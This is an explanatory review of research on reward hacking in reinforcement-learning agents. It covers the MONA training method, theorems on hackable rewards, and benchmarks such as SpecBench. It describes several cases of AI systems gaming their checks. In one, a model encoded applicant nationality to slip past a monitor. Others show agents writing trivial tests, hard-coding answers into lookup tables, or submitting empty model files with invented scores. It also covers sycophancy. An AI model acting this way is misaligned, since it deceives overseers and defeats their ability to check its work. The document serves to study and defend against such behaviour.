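
| | Easy to fix | Hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Hard-coded test answers | Sycophancy |
| Several steps | Trivially easy self-written tests | A long plan nobody understands |

A program that stores the expected answer for each test will fail on tests its author never saw, so the developer can remove the incentive to store answers by scoring the program on hidden tests.

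Sycophancy is also a single action, but there is no equivalent set of hidden answers to check it against. The reward is the users' own ratings, and the users like what they hear, so asking them again won't help. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot solve this, and recommend combining it with methods that improve the overseer's judgment.

In Farquhar and colleagues' coding environment, the agent needs two steps to gain reward by exploiting tests it wrote itself, but grading those tests for coverage as well as correctness is a fairly obvious remedy. They already had a set of high-quality tests, which they used to measure the agent's true performance, and could have rewarded the agent for passing them. They deliberately left these tests out of the reward to model a future in which overseers can only partly assess the work and must rely on the agent for the rest. This is reasonable to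 model, but it means the overseer lacked information by design. Giving it that information would have removed the reward advantage of the hack without changing how training passes reward back to earlier steps.

The last example is still hypothetical, since Move 37 itself was not a hack.

In the hard cases of both single-step and multi-step hacking, whoever supplies the reward cannot recognise the bad behaviour even while looking at it. A person can miss it in a single flattering paragraph. The worry that training will teach a model to hide its hacks also applies to short ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes a small language model that learned to overwrite tests in a coding environment and to be sycophantic in a medical chat. The researchers were studying how to penalise such behaviour during training, given that training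 against a monitor could teach the model to evade it.

The four examples show that a multi-step hack isn't necessarily hard to fix, so supporters of the distinct-risk view need more evidence than the existence of such hacks. But four examples are too few to refute that view, because it is a claim about proportions. Its supporters expect a larger share of long hacks than short ones to be hard to fix, and they expect that share to grow as agents improve.

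### How far anyone can close the gap

Skalse and colleagues prove a mathematical limit on fixing rewards. Their first theorem concerns any set of policies that includes all the small variations around some policy, such as slight changes in how often it takes each action. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

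The cleaning robot shows why. Rewarding it for just the attic and bedroom was safe only because the robot either cleaned a room or didn't. If it can also choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while one that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these robots in opposite order.

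For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that a useful but imperfect proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected the theorem's conditions, adding that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are enough to show why this is needed. If the true reward prefers one of them, any proxy that tells them apart either ranks them correctly or reverses them, so it cannot be both imperfect and safe.

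The first theorem gives reason to doubt that the gap can be closed completely, but it doesn't support the view that multi-step reward hacking is a distinct risk. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds to actions, so an imperfect reward is hackable in principle in short tasks as well as long ones. The coin-tossing robot, for example, runs into trouble in what could be a single decision about which rooms to clean.

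A hack also matters in practice only if training finds it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict for this reason. It counts any disagreement between the true and proxy reward functions, even when the proxy gives a low score to very good behaviour that the agent is very unlikely to discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they judged that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

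A designer might therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense for policies of any length. However, an agent could meet this guarantee and fall well short of what the designer wanted.

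Skalse and colleagues concluded that better rewards would not be enough to prevent hacking, and that developers must limit which policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard training optimises, or stop relying on reward. They recommended that developers who do use a learned reward treat it as a way to produce a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then validate that policy before deploying it.

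## What happens when later reward no longer reaches earlier actions

To test whether multi-step hacks are a separate problem, researchers can give two agents the same feedback but let later reward reach earlier actions in only one of them. If the two kinds of hack arise differently, cutting off later reward should remove the multi-step hacks but not the single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison in three environments. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step on its own reward and on an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be.

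### What each method rewards

In ordinary RL, the best action in state $s_i$ is the one with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right]\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over what might happen next if the agent keeps following its policy, and $T$ is the last step of the episode. MONA drops the sum and puts a single number in its place:

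$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{a}\left( r^{I}(s_i,a) + r^{A}(s_i,a)\right)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Ordinary RL and MONA score the move that blocks the camera in Camera Dropbox differently. Ordinary RL gives this move, the sixth in the twenty-move hack, a credit of 1.85 because two boxes later go into the hole. Suppose an honest agent could deliver a box in five moves from here, and the blocking move would delay delivery by another four. An overseer who expects one delivery would give the honest move an approval of 0.96 and the blocking move 0.92. After a penalty of 0.01 per move, the scores under MONA are 0.95 and 0.91, which favours the honest move. The overseer only needs to see no use for the blocking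 move, and doesn't have to recognise it as a hack.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what ordinary RL agents and MONA agents have an incentive to control. Their diagram has arrows from causes to effects and marks the quantities that training tries to raise. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a marked quantity. Under ordinary RL, such a path runs through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, an action still affects later states and rewards, but training doesn't count them when it reinforces that action. The agent therefore has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by setting up a more favourable judgment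 later.

The theorem describes incentives and doesn't guarantee how a trained agent will behave. An agent could still take the first half of a hack by chance, if that half looks good by itself. Shortening the horizon also has no reliable effect on reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They still think that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than optimizing for one.

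The MONA paper also proves that a MONA agent can outperform its overseer. If the approval equals the return an expert would go on to earn, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every state. Imitating the expert could only match the expert's performance.

Another result in the MONA paper implies a limit on the protection. If the overseer's approval equals the highest return that could still be earned under the environment's reward, MONA produces the policy that is optimal for that reward. In Camera Dropbox, that policy is to block the camera, so an overseer who forecast the flawed reward perfectly would teach the agent the hack. MONA protects against a hack only if the overseer does not count the hack's later reward as a benefit.

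### Agents that write their own tests

The first experiment used the coding environment in which an agent writes ten tests and then a program that has to pass them. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Farquhar and colleagues trained it on 649 programming problems and evaluated it on another 500. Each problem came with ten to twenty of the high-quality tests that they kept out of the reward.

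The model was already good at the programming problems, so training had little to improve. The researchers therefore told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions. They believe these instructions subtly affected what the model explored during training.

The grade for the tests carries a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose an agent can write ten trivial tests or ten thorough ones. Both sets earn 0.1 because every test is correct. The agent's program passes all the trivial tests, for a reward of 1, but would pass only 60 percent of the thorough ones, for a reward of 0.6. Apart from small adjustments for format and length, ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with 1.1 for the trivial tests and 0.7 for the thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

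MONA removes the reward for writing trivial tests but doesn't train the agent to write thorough ones. The agent's tests then depend mostly on how it wrote them at the start of training, when they were usually correct but somewhat narrow.

Both agents began to write better programs after 300 to 400 training updates. By then, the ordinary RL agent's tests were already narrower than the MONA agent's. On a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, it tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

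By about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent was hacking heavily. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary RL agent settled on programs that returned a constant.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times, with a different random seed each time. Ordinary RL earned more of the reward used in training, but MONA did better on the high-quality tests. The MONA agents had tried the hack during training, so they didn't avoid it merely because they never found it.

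### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

In the second experiment, the same model first summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A second copy of the model, which training did not change, monitored the summaries and penalised any reference to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues generated the applications so that using nationality would increase reward. They labeled each applicant "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30 percent of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. Nationality therefore always predicted the rewarded answer, while finances predicted it 70 percent of the time.

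A decision earned 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not. The best average reward available without using nationality was therefore:

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

The MONA agent ended up at about this level. The ordinary RL agent exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. Both agents' average penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To check that nationality was responsible, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the label and everything else the same. The ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. The ordinary RL agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly through the way it described applicants. These results held across five random seeds.

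Unlike in the hypothetical ransomware case, the penalty may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, yet it still conveyed nationality only indirectly. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that this reluctance shaped which strategies it tried.

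The unfinished study *Do models say what they learn?* found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The researchers used RL to teach it simple biases in loan approval, such as accepting every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely mentioned either in its reasoning.

The loan experiment is therefore good evidence that passing reward back to earlier actions can teach an agent to smuggle information past a monitor, but much weaker evidence that training against the monitor causes this.

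### Whether the loan hack needed both steps

A hack in a two-step environment may depend on only one of the steps. The agent might have learned to write summaries that would sway any reader, in which case its second step contributed nothing new. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent's summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had not undergone the training, and letting it make the decisions.

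They measured how much the agent's reward depended on making the decision itself:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{\text{agent's reward} - \text{frozen model's reward}}{\text{agent's reward}}$$

For example, if the agent earned 0.8 and the frozen model earned 0.7 from the same summaries, the advantage would be 12.5 percent. If the frozen model earned only 0.4, the advantage would be 50 percent.

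Early in ordinary RL training, the agent's advantage was low because its summaries worked almost as well on the frozen model. The agent was exploiting the way an ordinary reader would respond to the summaries, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as essentially a single-step hack. The advantage rose through training as the agent got better at reading nationality from its own summaries and the frozen model did worse with them. The hack had become multi-step because it now depended on coordination between the agent's two steps.

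The measure can't detect hacking by itself. The MONA agent had an advantage of about 50 percent because it wrote neutral summaries and learned to make good decisions from them. The change of nationality identifies the hack, and the frozen model then helps to show which steps the hack needed.

The early version of the hack also complicates the distinction between single-step and multi-step hacks. The agent had to learn new behavior only in the first step, but the reward for it came at the second. Under MONA, the agent would have had no reason to learn even this version, because MONA does not use the reward for the decision to train the summary. MONA therefore removes hacks that depend on later reward, whether or not the agent coordinates its steps. This category differs slightly from the multi-step hacks in the paper's definition.

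### Longer plans on the grid

The language-model experiments had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox to study longer plans. In their main Camera Dropbox experiments, they calculated the agent's policy with value iteration, which repeatedly updates a table of how good each state is. This let them set the optimization horizon anywhere from one step (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary RL).

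The approval was calculated from a policy that already did the task as intended, with random noise added to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval, a horizon of one step produced the intended behaviour. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera and push in both boxes. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed strongly without hacking at at least one horizon.

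Without any approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval. This suggests that a poor enough overseer can be worse than none at preventing hacking.

In a second set of experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a neural network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA learned to deliver one box. The researchers then applied MONA to a policy that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack. This is strong evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

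They also varied the hack's difficulty in a version with four partly transparent boxes, where the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without hacking appearing.

This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that the number of steps in a hack affects whether a given training method will find it, but longer hacks were harder to learn. On a fixed horizon, a hack with many steps may be less of a threat than one with few. Longer hacks become a greater concern when developers extend the horizon, for example by training on the result of a whole task. Developers also won't know in advance how many steps an undiscovered hack needs, so Farquhar and colleagues advise choosing the horizon conservatively.

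### When approval depends on results

An overseer could judge an action better by checking what it leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan environment. They gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. They still trained the agent on one step at a time.

The hack returned because the agent had learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen model, and changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions. Although short-sighted training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later step, the approval had given it an incentive to influence the frozen model's.

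MONA therefore works only if training does not pass later reward back to earlier actions and the overseer does not reintroduce that reward through the approval.

The second requirement leaves a range of options. In the most cautious version, overseers approve an action only if it would help them complete the task themselves. A looser version, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be right, lets overseers predict how useful an action will be to the agent without seeing what the agent does next. Overseers could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. But traders might notice that a summary reveals the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward without explaining why. The overseer would approve the hack without understanding it. At the far end, an overseer who watches the real outcome and passes its reward back recreates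 ordinary RL.

This is a problem for the ordinary-gaming view, which implies that better checks are the remedy. Checking more of the consequences normally makes a reward more accurate, but in the loan environment it restored the incentive for multi-step hacking that MONA had removed. However, the experiment still scored the frozen model's decisions against the same biased labels, so it did not test what happens when the outcome measure is sound.

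Developers can also change how later reward reaches earlier steps without cutting it off. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work on process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. Ordinary RL adds up the scores of the later steps. In that work, using the lowest of those scores instead substantially reduced hacking.

Suppose one answer has three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has two steps that score 0.8 each. The first answer has the higher sum, 2.0 against 1.6, but the lower minimum, 0.2 against 0.8. If training uses the minimum, an agent can't make up for a bad step by adding good-looking ones. This is not a test of MONA, because later scores still affect earlier steps. But it suggests that the way training combines rewards can cause hacking even when the rewards stay the same, and that there are milder remedies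 than ignoring future rewards.

### An inconclusive auction and a small reproduction

Farquhar and colleagues left their auction game out of the main results. In this game, two agents could have let each other win at low prices. Each agent had a private limit on what it should pay in each auction, and if it won, it earned the difference between that limit and the price. Each agent was certain to have the higher limit in half of the auctions, so taking turns would have been profitable.

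The researchers expected only ordinary RL to discover this arrangement. The ordinary RL agents found ways to signal their limits to each other, but they ended up bidding normally, as the MONA agents did, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

Heath's March 2026 reproduction appears to be the only follow-up experiment on MONA so far, and nobody seems to have published a test with a larger model or a longer language-model task. Heath reran the value-iteration version of Camera Dropbox, but for the neural-network version took the main comparison from the original team's released data and did not repeat the training.

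Heath's new question was whether MONA would still work if a learned model gave the approval, as one probably would in practice. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and one to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first prediction minus the second.

| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
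| Ordinary RL, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval produced no hacking, but also very little useful behaviour. The best run's average return was −0.363, not much better than the −0.50 an agent would get by wandering for 50 moves without delivering a box.

Training was also very short, with 1,536 steps in the best run compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most settings had only one random seed. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the hack or neither. The result leaves open whether a learned overseer is safe, and we can't use it to estimate how much MONA would reduce capability after full training.

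### What environments built for hacking can establish

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to make multi-step hacking easy to see. In early versions of the coding environment, the model was so unlikely to try hacking that ordinary RL and MONA both produced honest agents. The experiments therefore don't show how often ordinary RL would lead to multi-step hacks in normal training.

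Building a hack into an environment is reasonable when the aim is to test a remedy, just as researchers infect cells to test a drug. A more important question is how well the environments represent long tasks. In the language model experiments, reward could pass from a later step to an earlier one at only one point, and the researchers knew where it was. In a task of several hundred steps, an overseer would have to make several hundred judgments, and the two-step experiments don't show whether errors in those judgments would accumulate or cancel out.

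The loan hack also has a local fix, like the coverage check for the coding agent and the penalty for a second box. Every application follows the same template, so a short program could delete the applicant's nationality before the agent sees it. (Real applications would be harder to clean, because a name or an employer can hint at nationality.)

Defenders of MONA can answer that all of these fixes require somebody to know about the hack, whereas the feedback MONA used in the language-model experiments didn't identify it. This is an advantage if designers can't foresee a hack. But somebody still has to put MONA's step boundaries in the right places, which in the loan environment meant between the summary and the decision.

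The comparison is also incomplete, because Farquhar and colleagues mainly measured the removal of multi-step hacks. They don't report how often agents trained with each method hard-coded the expected test answers, a single-step hack that MONA does nothing to prevent. Single-step hacks very plausibly survive, because their reward arrives immediately, but this claim rests more on that reasoning than on data.

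The experiments show that these hacks depended on later reward reaching earlier actions. The two kinds of hack therefore arise differently, but none of the three experiments involved asking anyone to find or patch a hack.

### Whether short-sighted training makes a short-sighted agent

Richard Ngo argued against this kind of training in 2020. He pointed out that an agent rewarded one step at a time can still plan far ahead. If the overseer approves of actions that will prove useful later, the agent does well by working out which actions those are, and that may require long-term planning.

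Ngo supported this with a formula. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's score for action $a$ in state $s$. There is always a reward function that would lead an ordinary, far-sighted agent to the same best policy:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The reward for an action is its own score minus the best score available in the next state $s'$. In the earlier Camera Dropbox example, the honest move scored 0.95 and the best move after it would score 0.96. With $\gamma = 1$, the converted reward is −0.01, the usual penalty for a move.

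Ngo concluded that developers might as well use the equivalent reward and let the agent work out which actions deserve credit. Shah, who was later senior author on the MONA paper, agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking and that the equivalent reward would be safe to use. But he saw no point in converting to it, because the overseer had already worked out which actions deserved credit and the agent would have to repeat that work.

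The twenty-move hack returned 1.80 under the original, flawed reward, but it can't beat the honest delivery under the converted reward. Suppose the overseer expects a ten-move delivery, which gives the best opening move a score of 0.90. The converted rewards over an episode then add up to at most 0.90, because each move loses the difference between its score and the best available score.

The formula therefore supports the ordinary-gaming view in principle, because for any behaviour that MONA favours, a better reward would lead ordinary RL to favour it too. In practice, designers would need the overseer's scores to calculate that reward, so they would still have to do the work that MONA requires. Ngo also noted that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training process.

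Shah's main defence was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, because an agent that maximises almost any simple reward over a long period benefits from gaining power. A small error in approval is unlikely to do this, he argued, since the overseer would have to approve of the steps towards power. In the boat race, for example, a person would not have approved of steering in circles. Ngo replied that an equally attentive person could also have withheld the reward. Shah basically agreed but thought people were better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

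They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer in effect reads the propaganda, is swayed by it and approves the opening. With a less detailed prediction, the overseer can't train the agent to do tasks that depend on fine detail, such as building a rocket, where the agent needs approval for making particular nuts and bolts months before anyone uses them.

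Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole trajectory before approving each action in it. Ngo objected that this would restore the incentive for manipulation, because if the agent had fooled the overseer by the end, the overseer would approve every step that led there. Shah agreed that an overseer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should not wait that many actions before giving approval. The loan experiment with the frozen model later supported Ngo's objection, because the agent learned to influence the simulation when approval depended on a simulated outcome.

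MONA avoids that failure by not letting outcomes affect the approval. The other half of Ngo's dilemma is unresolved, because nobody has shown that an overseer that the agent can't influence can also predict well enough to train it on a task like the rocket.

### What it costs to rely on the overseer's foresight

Byrnes accepted that this kind of training would stop an AI from gradually learning to seek power in the real world, but he expected it to make a capable AI much less useful. He asked readers to imagine an employee who believes, each time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press Send, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. This employee would care how the email looks but not at all what happens when somebody reads it. Even a lazy or selfish human worker cares about that, because they know they'll have to deal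 with the reply.

The overseer therefore has to judge whether each action helps the project, because the agent has no reason of its own to prefer actions that do. Byrnes described an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to treat steel. This might be an excellent question, but the overseer can't tell without understanding the design so far, as well as a good deal of engineering and metallurgy. Besides confirming that the question is reasonable, the overseer must be able to pick it out from a thousand or a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing. Byrnes thought this might require the overseer to redo much of the project.

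He expected the loss in performance to be especially large for actions taken to gather information, and for good moves that people can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues concede the second point, writing that a MONA agent would find AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn because the foresight behind it surprised people. They see this as the tradeoff for not learning harmful strategies that are equally hard to understand.

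The experiments provide little evidence of how much useful performance is lost under MONA. MONA earned less of the training reward and did better by the designers' real standards, but only because the designers had made the reward misleading. With an accurate reward, earning less would mean doing the task worse. The theorem about experts is somewhat reassuring because it shows that an agent can improve on its overseer, but it assumes perfect training and an approval that correctly values the expert's plan from every state.

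Byrnes also doubted that removing the incentive would be enough to prevent long-term goals. A competent overseer considers the future when judging actions, so an AI must form expectations about the future to predict what the overseer will approve of. Training could then strengthen a preference for certain future outcomes, because such a preference usually helps the AI propose steps the overseer likes. In an unfamiliar situation, the AI might pursue those outcomes against the overseer's wishes. Farquhar and colleagues similarly concede that a model with an established character may pursue hacks that its RL training never encouraged.

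In early 2025, Shah gave a more optimistic example of the effect on performance. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table, and an inattentive overseer approves a click on the menu instead of the booking link. At the next step, the overseer can see that the agent is on the wrong page and approve going back. The agent wastes a few clicks but still books the table. Shah also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which he thought was safe and would prevent many simple mistakes.

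Withholding later reward from earlier actions works when a mistake shows up on the next screen. But a supplier's answer about steel might not prove useful until months later, when somebody tests the wing.

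## Whether reward hacking grows with the length of the task

If the distinct-risk view is right, reward hacking should get worse as tasks get longer, because more steps give an agent more ways to set up a reward it hasn't earned. By 2026, several groups had tested either whether a finished model cheats more on longer tasks or whether training a model on long tasks teaches it multi-step exploits. The distinct-risk view is mainly a claim about training, but most of the measurements are of finished models, which are much easier to test.

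### Thirty programs with hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI released the benchmark *SpecBench* in May 2026. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The smallest program, a parser for the JSON data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code in the benchmark's reference version. The largest, an operating system kernel, takes about 110,000.

Each task has two sets of tests. Each visible test checks a single feature, and the agent can run these tests any number of times. The held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check combinations of features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a program that fully met it would pass both sets.

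Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" of a program $c$ as the share of visible tests it passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes:

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c)$$

The experiment covered about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, which was run with several other models. In each run, an outer search program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its code and decided which version to build on. In most settings, the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the differences between agents showed up in the held-out tests.

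Larger programs had larger gaps between their pass rates on visible and held-out tests. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The largest task is about 73 times the size of the smallest, so on this trend its 90th percentile would be about 50 points higher. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

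The trend is loose, since code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). Some small programs have features that interact in more difficult ways than those of large programs that divide neatly into parts. Zhao and colleagues think the gap grows because the number of connections between features grows faster than the number of tests of single features. For example, going from ten features to forty raises the number of pairs that could go wrong from 45 to 780, or about 17 times as many.

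### A gap without an exploit

That explanation doesn't require the agent to exploit anything. Suppose an agent honestly fixes its program until every visible test passes, and each connection between features works 90 percent of the time. A held-out test that depends on two connections passes 81 percent of the time, and one that depends on five passes 59 percent of the time. The gap between the visible and held-out pass rates would be 19 points in the first case and 41 in the second.

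Zhao and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a 186,000-line C compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 had written it under continuous human supervision, and nobody had optimised it for *SpecBench*. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The test suite used during its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it could equally be called a missing feature that nobody had tested.

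Agents working on the same task without supervision did much worse, with a median gap of 55 points under one search method. Even so, when the researchers inspected programs by hand across the benchmark, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say that the agent was not deliberately hacking. (The benchmark lists only 11 held-out tests for this task, so each one moves the gap by about nine points.)

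Adding tests of combined features to the visible set narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9. But the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others, probably because the combinations were hard to get right. If agents had merely lacked a reason to make the features work together, the added tests should have closed the gap.

Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. We would expect this if the gap mostly measured incompetence. It fits poorly with the distinct-risk view, which implies that hacking will become a bigger problem as agents improve.

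Other benchmarks suggest the opposite. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the evidence on whether more capable models hack more as mixed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Its study used SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems whose published fixes an agent may be able to find. An auditing model classified 63 percent of one Claude model's successful solutions as known fixes it had retrieved. The two results are compatible because a more capable model is better at finding published fixes, while a less capable one is more likely to write features that don't fit together.

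Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, some because the hidden tests check for details that the instructions leave out. *SpecBench* is partly protected against this because its reference programs pass every test, which shows that the tests can be passed. But an honest reader of the specification might still not be able to tell what the tests require.

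The authors' employer is another reason for some caution. Three of the four authors also helped create AIDE, one of the search programs in the study, so they have a stake in how people evaluate coding agents. However, AIDE selected the most embarrassing result they report.

### Long tasks with short exploits

That result came from the compiler task. During the run, Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. Another version ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the table because it had the higher visible score.

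The compiler is one of the largest tasks in the benchmark, but the exploit was to hard-code the test answers, which Farquhar and colleagues saw as a single-step hack. Building the table of answers took more than one command, but a programmer could understand the trick in a minute.

Code size therefore measures how much work the honest solution takes, not how many steps of a hack depend on one another. A larger task might allow a more intricate hack, or the same short hack might just save more work. Counts of the agent's actions, such as the 30 to 40 or more steps in some *SWE-Marathon* exploit attempts, don't measure that dependence either.

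An agent that works for longer also gets more chances to find a short exploit. Zhao and colleagues include an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a full training workload that used it. After 10 rounds of optimisation, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. After 100 rounds on the same tasks, the difference was 57.8 points. A single edit could introduce an exploit, and the search would tend to keep it because it scored well.

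In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on chains of up to seven tasks, such as cleaning data, extracting features from it and training a model on them. Each task needed the files from the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The exploit rate jumped at five tasks, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

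Length alone doesn't obviously explain why the exploit rate jumps at chains of five tasks. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth task, which is the first to be graded on hidden data. Agents can check their own work on the first four tasks but not on the fifth, which would make them more likely to take a shortcut. This is plausible, but the sample is small. Each model attempted five chains of each length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1 percent at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

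Chains of five much simpler tasks had an average exploit rate of only 2.3 percent, which suggests that difficulty matters as well as length. Thaman also made the main tasks harder without changing the available exploits. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, where a tool call is one command or file operation. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, including these four:

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder versions |
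|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rise for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself, and the harder versions also had tighter time limits and more distractions. The exploits could also stay very short. In one task, an agent had to find certain records in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a leftover file with the answers and copied them in two calls.

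Some of the exploits were closer to the multi-step kind. The most common category, at 31 percent, was faking or skipping earlier work to get credit for later work. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and worked out that it never opened the trained model. It then handed in an empty model file with invented scores. Reading the program earned no reward by itself, but it let the agent work out which fakes would pass.

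Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, separated difficulty from length more clearly, although this was not their main aim. They added exploits to text games and wrote software that automatically flags an agent for using one. Alongside each game, the agent can browse files that may include the solution or the game's faulty source code. In Wordle, where the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, the faulty code fills in a guess that is too short with letters from the answer, so an agent can guess a single letter and learn the rest of the word.

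One study made the puzzle Tower of Hanoi harder by increasing the number of disks from three to seven, which raises the minimum number of moves from 7 to 127. It made Wordle harder by cutting the number of guesses from six to two. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games. Since the harder version of Wordle is shorter, hacking can evidently increase without the task getting longer.

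In another experiment, Roth and colleagues made the exploit harder to reach. At the easiest level, they told the agent where the Wordle solution was. At the hardest, the agent had to find the encrypted solution among decoy files, find the key in a different folder and decrypt the solution, and none of these steps would help without the others. Of the measurements on finished models, this one comes closest to varying the number of jointly necessary steps.

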